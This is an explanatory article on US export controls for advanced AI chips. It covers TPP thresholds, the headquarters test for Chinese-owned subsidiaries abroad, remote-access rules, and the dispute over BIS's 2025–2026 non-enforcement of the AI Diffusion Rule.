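# Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies and US controls on advanced AI chips

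## When does selling an AI chip abroad need a US license?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. A Chinese company can still use these chips outside China. It can own a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore that buys chips and runs a data center there, or it can rent computing time over the internet in someone else's data center. Whether US law allows either has depended on the date, the chip and the wording of a few paragraphs of regulation. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the e-commerce group Alibaba are the best known of the Chinese companies that reportedly obtained computing power abroad.

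The chips discussed here are AI accelerators, which perform a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output is good. Both training and running the model consist mostly of this arithmetic. The Californian company Nvidia sells the most widely used accelerators, including the H100, which went on sale in 2022. A typical server holds eight accelerators, and a data center for training large models links thousands.

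The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export license. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS impose a final rule without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, so the rules can change without warning. BIS invoked this power in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

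### Why the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and contractors in several countries build it into servers. A finished server can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States, but the EAR still apply to it. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it meets any of the conditions in BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. For example, an item qualifies if it was produced in the United States, or if it is a foreign product and controlled American parts make up more than a set percentage of its value.

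For AI chips, the important route is the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the EAR cover a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. Engineers design advanced chips with American software, and the factories use American machines, so a chip made in Taiwan falls within the rule. The version for advanced computing applies whatever the chip's destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

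If an item is subject to the EAR, the seller has to check whether it needs a license, and check again whenever certain things happen to the item. Many ordinary goods are subject to the regulations but can be exported without a license.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a license. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. (Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts, but that matters little for hardware.) BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Under both definitions, stopovers don't change the destination, so a server that passes through Singapore on its way to China counts as a shipment to China. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use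 or end user within one foreign country. The item doesn't have to move, so a company abroad that sells a server to its neighbor makes an in-country transfer even if the server stays in the same rack.

### Which chips the rules cover

BIS sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified 3A090 into two paragraphs, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for a band of weaker ones. Paragraphs .a and .b of 4A090, the matching code for computers, cover computers, assemblies and components that contain those chips. A later paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers mount next to the processor.

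The ".z" paragraphs apply the chip controls to products classified under other codes. A server that holds H100s usually also encrypts data, and encryption equipment has its own codes, 5A002 and 5A992. An exporter could classify the server under one of those codes and overlook the chips inside it. The 2022 rules covered such products with a catch-all phrase about any other listed item that met the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. In 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with explicit .z paragraphs in nine ECCNs. A server with both encryption and H100s now falls under 5A992.z, for example, and the chip controls apply to it. The EAR's collective name for these chips, computers and .z goods is "advanced computing items".

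What puts a chip in paragraph .a or .b is mainly its total processing performance (TPP). Technical Note 2 to the 3A090 entry gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Including it keeps a manufacturer's choice of number format from changing the score much, because an accelerator can generally do about twice as many operations per second if each number is half as long. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

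Nvidia's specification for the SXM version of the H100, used in large servers, gives 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed. The EAR exclude the shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion. Nvidia counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of that, or 989.5, and TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so TPP is the same. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288, but the EAR use the highest result.

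A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. This second test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same technology as smaller chips. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters and has a density of about 19, so it meets the second test too.

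### Licenses, and how BIS decides on them

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise prohibit. A license exception lets a seller go ahead without applying if the deal meets published conditions. In 2023, for example, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported it in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), alongside a new duty to notify BIS of exports of certain chips just below the restricted threshold. A seller who ships without a required license risks civil penalties, and BIS can also cut off a foreign company's access to American exports.

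Whether BIS grants a license depends partly on its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects an application unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the facts of each application without presuming an outcome. When BIS moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast that the change would bring 100 more applications a year.

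Whether a sale needs a license depends largely on Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, which is why the chip rules refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

There are three kinds of control, and a seller has to check all of them.

A destination-based control depends on where the item is going. The seller finds the reason for control in the item's ECCN entry, then looks up the destination country on a chart in the EAR, where an X means a license is required.

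An end-user control depends on who receives the item, wherever the recipient is. The standard example is the Entity List. Sellers usually need a license to send even everyday goods to the companies and institutions it names. Since November 2023, a broader end-user control, the headquarters test, has applied to advanced chips. It covers any company that is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent company is.

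Whether an end-use control applies depends on what the recipient will do with the item. Older examples cover weapons programs, while newer ones cover supercomputers and, since November 2026, data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

These controls apply independently, so a sale to a country with no X on the chart may still need a license because of the buyer or the use. The same is true if a license exception removes the destination requirement.

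### One server, three sales

A seller needs a US license to send a server with eight H100s to an AI company in Shanghai. China is in Country Group D:5, so the destination alone triggers the requirement. The location of the company's headquarters would also trigger it.

The outcome of the application depends on the route. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 as an example, and the older H100 is also within both limits. The rule requires an independent laboratory to test the goods in the United States, limits total shipments of the product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received, and requires the recipient to screen its users to keep out unauthorized ones. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of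 denial still applies to a server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai.

Now suppose the buyer is the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia. It is registered in Malaysia, has an address and perhaps staff there, and will keep the server there. For most of the period since 2022, the destination alone would not have triggered a license requirement. The one earlier rule that required a license for Malaysia, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was part of a worldwide system that BIS never enforced. The sale therefore needed a license if an end-user control applied, and BIS says one did. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the requirement for companies with Chinese parents to November 17, 2023, and confirms that it applies even if the buyer is outside China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *‘Enforcement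 Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) that sellers cannot rely on the buyer's physical location alone.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for operations outside China by companies headquartered there, even for the chips it was now willing to consider for China itself. On paper, then, a US exporter has a better chance of getting a license to ship a server to a company in Shanghai than to ship the same server to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

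Since November 19, 2026, the second sale has also triggered a license requirement based on destination. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added this requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted from there. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting, but a Chinese company's subsidiary is not.

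In the third sale, the buyer is a Malaysian-owned cloud company with no Chinese parent. It installs the server in its own data center and rents it to the company in Shanghai, whose engineers log in from China. They can use eight H100s, just as they could through a subsidiary. But the headquarters test depends on who receives the chips, and the recipient here is Malaysian, so the test would not cover this deal however strictly BIS applied it to subsidiaries.

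The rental itself did not count as an export either. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. The hardware stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of calculations. On Wiley's reading, US export controls before November 2026 did not bar a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a license.

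The November 2026 rule closed that gap with an end-use control. It requires a license if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center providing a significant volume of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. One server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold. Renting out that server alone would not trigger the control, but renting out 95 of them to Chinese customers would. The seller would still need a license to ship even one server to the cloud company, but only because the destination is Malaysia.

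If the cloud company later sold the server to the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary, the end user would change and the sale would be an in-country transfer. The headquarters test would then apply, even if the server never moved.

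## When did US chip rules begin to follow the buyer's headquarters?

The headquarters test came a year after the first chip controls. On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule that created the codes 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send the items they covered to China, whoever the buyer was. BIS added Macau in January 2023. The buyer's ownership made no difference unless the buyer was on the Entity List. If a Chinese company registered a subsidiary in Singapore and had it order the same chips, the chip controls didn't require the seller to get a license.

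The 2022 rule also contained end-use controls, but these too applied only to end uses in China. One, for example, covered items for supercomputers located in China, so it did not apply if a Chinese company built an equally powerful machine in Malaysia.

In 2022, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covered chips made in Taiwan only if the seller knew they were going to China, or into equipment going there. It did not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Singapore, so BIS could not require a license for that chip unless it was subject to the EAR for some other reason. To reach Chinese subsidiaries abroad, BIS would therefore have to extend its jurisdiction as well as add a license requirement.

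BIS justified the 2022 controls by the risk that advanced chips would help China modernize its military and monitor its citizens. For AI, keeping the chips out of China only partly addresses that risk. BIS pointed out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, so a company can train a model in Singapore and run it in Shanghai.

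### The early reports about SenseTime

Several early accounts of Chinese subsidiaries buying restricted chips go back to one Financial Times article from March 2023. Its best-known example was SenseTime, a facial recognition company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*, SenseTime bought equipment through subsidiaries that were not on the US blacklist. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds SenseTime's reply that it complied with international trade standards.

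This probably wasn't an early case of a Chinese company buying chips abroad. In the opening of the Financial Times article, which the technology news site Slashdot reproduced in *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, the purchases go through "subsidiary companies in China". SenseTime reportedly used a gap in the Entity List, which applied to the companies it named but not automatically to their subsidiaries. That gap was older than the chip controls and separate from them. After October 2022, a subsidiary in China also needed a license to get an Nvidia A100 (the H100's predecessor), because the chip would still be going to China.

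In *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS counts both SenseTime and the voice recognition company iFlytek among the firms that got around the October 2022 controls. The description fits iFlytek better. Like SenseTime, iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019, and its employees told the Financial Times that it rented time on other companies' A100s. They said this was expensive but workable, and that renting for long periods was much the same as owning.

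Renting was apparently an established business by then. *Restricted Chips Slip Through* mentions a Shanghai cloud service, AI-Galaxy, that had bought its chips before the ban and charged $10 an hour for eight A100s. An American company was also renting A100s to Chinese customers, and an employee said its lawyers believed the export controls didn't cover cloud computing. There is much less evidence of purchases through foreign companies. The summary calls shell companies headquartered in other countries "another avenue", but its one concrete detail is that many customers had approached an executive at a Shenzhen cloud provider through shell companies. Those customers wanted to rent chips in China, not buy them abroad.

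The 2023 reports are good evidence that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips and that the Entity List did not cover subsidiaries. They contain little evidence about whether Chinese companies were already building data centers overseas.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 controls and answered them in the revised rule it released on October 17, 2023. Most of the new provisions, including the headquarters test, took effect on November 17.

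The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped the connection speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, so exports of the A800 and H800 needed licenses too.

It also changed where the license requirement applied in two ways. First, BIS extended the requirement from China and Macau to three country groups: D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It left out countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for allies and close partners. The added countries included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS's reason was that chips sent to these countries might be diverted to China.

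BIS wrote the headquarters test for every country outside the longer list, including Malaysia, Singapore and close US allies such as Japan and Britain. The test, in § 744.23(a)(3)(i), required a license to send the listed items to "an entity that is headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. (What counts as an "ultimate parent" has been in dispute since.) The paragraph gives one example, a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere. The test also covered companies from the other D:5 countries, which are those under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 embargoed countries at the time.

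The test covered all advanced computing items (3A090, 4A090 and the .z goods), so both the powerful chips in 3A090.a and the weaker ones in 3A090.b needed a license.

BIS called this an end-use control, although it applied regardless of what the recipient did with the chips. Shipping a server of H100s to the Tokyo office of a Chinese company required a license even if the office planned to use it for weather forecasting. The rule applied only if the seller had "knowledge", at the time of shipment, that the item was going to such a company, so it worked best when the seller knew who owned its customer.

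In the notice accompanying the rule, BIS said it wanted to stop companies from China, Macau and the embargoed countries from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models that threatened US national security. It was therefore more concerned about subsidiaries using chips abroad than about them smuggling chips into China. BIS also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian and military institutions to share technology, had made it much harder for the government and exporters to identify purely civilian deals. This helps to explain why BIS didn't try to separate harmless Chinese companies from dangerous ones.

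Headquarters also began to matter in other parts of the regulations. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips going anywhere in the world if a company that met the headquarters test was a party to the deal, for example as the purchaser or as an intermediary receiving the goods. This closed the gap for chips made in Taiwan. In countries on the longer list, where every buyer needed a license, headquarters affected whether BIS was likely to grant one. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, BIS would presume approval for most applicants but denial for the subsidiary of a Chinese company.

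Another paragraph, § 744.23(a)(3)(ii), covered certain chip design technology that companies headquartered in China or the other listed places had developed and wanted to send abroad for manufacture. BIS added it to stop Chinese chip designers from avoiding the foreign direct product rules by working through other countries.

### What the 2023 rule left unsettled

BIS never defined "headquartered". It asked the public how to define the term and whether sellers could get the information needed to judge a foreign customer's status. A corrections rule that took effect on April 4, 2024 still offered no guidance on the question, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Rules*.

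The April 2024 corrections did make licenses harder to get. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore, but according to Akin Gump, the review policy in § 744.23 had not included a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The corrections added one, which meant BIS would normally refuse a license.

BIS made it easier to sell chips it considered less sensitive through a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which was open to Chinese-owned buyers abroad as well as to buyers in China. The exception covered .b chips, and .a chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The seller had to notify BIS first, and BIS had 25 days to require a license application instead. An overseas subsidiary might obtain a powerful gaming card this way, but not an H100.

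Renting advanced chips through the cloud stayed legal. In the October 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on whether it should regulate customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure, and whether cloud providers could identify those customers. The 2024 corrections didn't address the subject.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country. It took effect the same day, but companies had until May 15 to comply, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

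One of BIS's reasons was that the existing controls were not stopping Chinese companies' subsidiaries from buying chips. BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in a range of "uncontrolled destinations" to buy chips subject to the EAR. Unlike in the SenseTime story, these subsidiaries were clearly outside China. In that passage, BIS doesn't name the companies or say when they bought the chips. The date matters because such purchases generally needed no license before November 17, 2023, while later ones did if the seller knew who the buyer's parent was.

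A worldwide license requirement depends less on what the seller knows. Under the headquarters test, a seller who didn't know that a Malaysian customer belonged to a Chinese group had no reason to contact BIS. If every sale needs a license or has to meet the conditions of an exception, the seller can't skip the paperwork because the customer looks local. BIS said the new requirement would let it examine any risky transaction and see where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were for. The drawback was that a rule aimed largely at diversion to China now applied to buyers with no connection to China.

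BIS split the destination control in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) into two parts. Part (A) imposed the worldwide requirement on 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the matching .z items, while Part (B) kept the older requirement for .b items going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. BIS also gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing its present worldwide scope.

The new rule changed the legal basis for requiring a license to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In 2024, a seller needed a license to send the subsidiary an H100 because of the headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3)(i). Under the new rule, the seller needed one because of § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which applied to everybody. Only the .b items stayed under the headquarters test in § 744.23. A special requirement for Chinese-owned buyers seemed redundant once all buyers needed a license, but removing it for the most powerful chips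 meant that their license requirement depended on a worldwide rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

An amendment published on January 16 also contained an error. Its license table for 3A090 applied the control to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", the chips that the worldwide requirement was meant to cover. BIS corrected the table in February 2025.

### Headquarters as an advantage

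The AI Diffusion Rule also used headquarters to decide who could avoid the licensing process. BIS had already done something similar on a smaller scale in § 744.23. It presumed approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owned a majority of their shares.

The new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let sellers supply the most powerful chips without a license to buyers in the United States and 18 favored places. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The buyer's headquarters, and that of any ultimate parent, also had to be in one of these places. A German company's data center in Frankfurt qualified, but a Polish company's in the same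 city did not, because Poland was not on the list.

Under the original 2023 headquarters test, a buyer passed unless it was connected to an embargoed country or Macau. The new exception reversed that approach by requiring both the buyer and its parent to come from a short list of favored places, which excluded Indian, Swiss and Singaporean companies as well as Chinese ones.

The exception also restricted rentals of computing power, which the 2023 rule had not. The chips' owner had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before letting a customer located or headquartered outside the favored places rent enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models. It also had to promise not to pass the chips on to such companies. For large orders, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

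For each buyer, the table lists the paragraph of the chip rules that required a license. It leaves out the Entity List and other general controls. The last column describes the AI Diffusion Rule as BIS wrote it.

| Buyer | October 2022 | From November 17, 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company in China | § 742.6(a)(6)(i) | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | .a: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)<br>.b: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B) |
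| Any company in the United Arab Emirates | None | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | .a: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)<br>.b: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B) |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | None | § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | .a: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)<br>.b: § 744.23(a)(3)(i) |
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | None | None | .a: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)<br>.b: none |
| German-owned company in Germany | None | None | .a: § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), unless the sale met the terms of the new exception<br>.b: none |

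## Could Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries buy the chips legally in 2025 and 2026?

On paper, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the most powerful AI chips only if the seller had a US license. But from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026, it was unclear whether BIS would enforce that requirement. Some US officials thought unlicensed sales had become legal, while BIS maintained that they never had. The disagreement began with a press release in which BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule without explaining what would happen to an older requirement that the rule had incorporated.

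### The May 2025 announcement

Two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

This did not repeal the rule. The Commerce Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only begun the process of repeal, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. BIS wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated a day earlier it wrote that it had "initiated" one, according to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

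Formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months and came only with the November 2026 rule. BIS had sent an earlier final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had described that earlier rule as rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it apparently meant to keep some of it.

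The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the most powerful (.a) chips from the headquarters test to the worldwide license requirement. So when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, sellers had to work out whether they still needed a license to sell them to a Chinese-owned buyer in a country such as Malaysia or Japan.

### The argument that the requirement lapsed

The case for a lapse has five steps:

1. From January 2025, § 744.23(a)(3)(i) no longer covered .a chips. The revised text that BIS (2025) adopted lists only the weaker .b items and high-bandwidth memory.
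2. That left § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as the only general provision requiring a license to send an .a chip to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. It applied to shipments "to or within any destination worldwide".
3. The worldwide requirement in that paragraph came from the AI Diffusion Rule.
4. BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.
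5. A press release cannot amend a regulation, so the old wording of § 744.23 did not come back.

If all this is right, a company could sell a server full of .a chips to the subsidiary without breaking any general chip rule that BIS was willing to enforce. Most of the steps follow from the text of the regulations. The fourth is weak because the announcement must have had some unstated exceptions.

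After January 2025, the license requirement for sending an H100 to Shanghai also came from § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). If BIS had stopped enforcing the whole paragraph, it would have allowed sales of the best American chips to China, and hardly anyone thought it had done that. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, by Bloomberg's Hawkins, reported that the industry widely understood BIS would keep enforcing the restrictions on the 45 countries it had covered since 2023. So everyone read an exception into the announcement, and the dispute is over how broad it was. The headquarters test survived if BIS meant to keep enforcing everything that predated the AI Diffusion Rule, but it lapsed for .a chips outside those 45 countries if BIS meant to keep only the restrictions on them.

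A lapse would also have meant that a seller needed a license to send the Malaysian subsidiary a weaker chip but not an H100, because the headquarters test in § 744.23 still covered .b chips. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, although careless drafting sometimes has unintended results.

### The argument that it survived

In its May 2026 guidance, BIS argued that sellers had needed a license to supply a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary since November 2023, and that the AI Diffusion Rule had merely "transferred" this requirement to § 742.6. On BIS's account, the May 2025 announcement suspended only the rule's "new compliance requirements", which didn't include this one, so BIS had never stopped enforcing it.

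Much depends on the word "new", which BIS used in 2026 to describe what it had announced a year earlier. GAO, which analyzed the press release itself, called the policy "categorical" and described it as an instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But GAO wasn't considering Chinese subsidiaries, and BIS also promised stronger chip controls in the release's title. A seller relying on the release would have had to believe that BIS had used it to allow Chinese companies to buy the best chips almost anywhere outside China, without saying so.

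BIS's later conduct also supports its account. In January 2026, it published a rule on how it would review license applications for advanced chips, which said that BIS "maintains" a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. It would be odd to keep that policy if nobody had to apply for a license for those sales. This isn't conclusive, because sellers still needed licenses for .b chips and for buyers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. But it was a public hint of BIS's position four and a half months before the guidance. According to Hawkins, some companies also kept applying for licenses, for example to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

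In its May 2026 guidance, BIS relied on a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, but in its November 2026 rule it wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". These positions are consistent only if BIS treats the part of the paragraph that applies to Chinese-owned buyers as a continuation of the 2023 rule.

The law firm Baker McKenzie reaches a similar result with a different argument. In its view, suspending the AI Diffusion Rule effectively brought back the 2023 version of § 744.23, which it calls a "snapback". This argument avoids enforcing one part of a suspended rule, but it conflicts with the fifth step above. The text of § 744.23 in force in 2025 didn't cover .a chips, and BIS did not rely on it.

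BIS has the better argument about what the law required, because the license requirement stayed in the regulations throughout. Its argument is weaker when it claims that sellers should have known BIS was still enforcing the requirement for some buyers and not others.

### What the Government Accountability Office decided

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether BIS should have submitted its announcement to Congress, and GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it under special procedures.

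GAO concluded that BIS had nothing to submit yet for the rescission, which was only planned. But it decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that BIS had to submit, because the policy was final, applied to every company that the AI Diffusion Rule covered, and changed what those companies had to do in practice.

The Commerce Department objected that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the policy to the Justice Department's 2018 decision to prosecute people who entered the country illegally, which GAO had not treated as a rule that had to be submitted to Congress. GAO replied that the 2018 decision had left duties under immigration law unchanged, whereas BIS was acting as though the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed. GAO also cited the department's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on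 the marketplace and third parties".

GAO's reasoning partly supports both sides of the argument about subsidiaries. It found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph in dispute, as an example. The law firm Pillsbury likewise concluded that no legally valid action had exempted companies from the rule. On this view, sending an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary without a license broke the rule, but so did sending one to a Malaysian-owned company, and BIS had indicated that it would not pursue such sales.

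The GAO decision changed little in practice. Holland & Knight's Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, and they think the decision mainly added to the confusion.

### The May 2026 guidance

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous paper titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The paper, which according to Hawkins was written outside the administration, argued that the non-enforcement policy had left Chinese companies with effectively no restrictions on getting the most advanced AI chips. BIS published its guidance on Sunday, May 31.

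In the guidance, BIS explained that it was still enforcing the license requirement under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) for .a items if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The non-enforcement policy covered that paragraph only for other buyers, so the guidance changed nothing for a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, for example.

BIS said the requirement applied to "all destinations outside the United States", so, as under the 2023 test, a subsidiary in an allied country such as Japan was not exempt. The phrase excludes sales inside the United States, which are not exports. Elsewhere in the guidance BIS mentions only exports, but § 742.6 also covers reexports and in-country transfers.

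BIS allowed only the license exceptions listed in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii). These include exceptions for certain temporary shipments and replacement parts. Notified Advanced Computing is also on the list, but it does not cover data center chips such as the H100.

It was unclear whether the guidance covered servers, because BIS had referred to ".a" items and many servers fall under the .z paragraphs. On June 17, BIS clarified in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance applied to 3A090.a chips and everything containing them, including 4A090.a computers and the related .z goods. Without that answer, a seller might have argued that the guidance covered chips sold on their own but not the servers they usually come in.

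### Who could have used the opening

The guidance changed nothing for Nvidia's own sales, a company official told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin, because the Commerce Department had already sent Nvidia a letter imposing a separate license requirement. Its rival AMD was under similar controls.

The argument for a lapse mattered more to the companies that build these chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them. Hawkins reported that at least some officials believed that, until the guidance appeared, these companies could legally have shipped Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, to Chinese firms in places like Singapore and Malaysia. But a BIS official told her that anyone who had done so without a license had broken the law. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always acted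 as if it didn't exist.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed with BIS and Nvidia. He argued that the policy had allowed overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips without a license and that Chinese companies had been doing so, "very likely at scale". Freifeld and Potkin quoted an industry source who put the number of chips exported in the hundreds of thousands. Five days later, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened.

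A legal opinion from BIS would be the best evidence for McGuire's view. The "floodgates" paper claims that BIS gave one in spring 2026, when it told a company in writing that the company needed no license to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The paper gives no evidence for this, and the BIS official called the claim false. But when Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written message, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

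Law firms mostly accepted BIS's account once it was public. Greenberg Traurig found the enforcement pause "narrower than some industry participants may have assumed", and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) treats the guidance as a reminder. Trade lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction, as the South China Morning Post's Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

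This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firms wrote after BIS had announced its position, and a lawyer advising exporters has good reason to recommend the cautious reading. Hawkins's sources told her that some export control specialists had said privately that the requirement wasn't in effect before the guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also acknowledges that the May 2025 announcement had confused the industry.

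### Liability for earlier sales

BIS made the requirement stricter than it had been in 2023 by relying on § 742.6. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that § 744.23 depended on the seller's "knowledge", while § 742.6 imposes strict liability. A seller can therefore violate § 742.6 without knowing who owns its customer.

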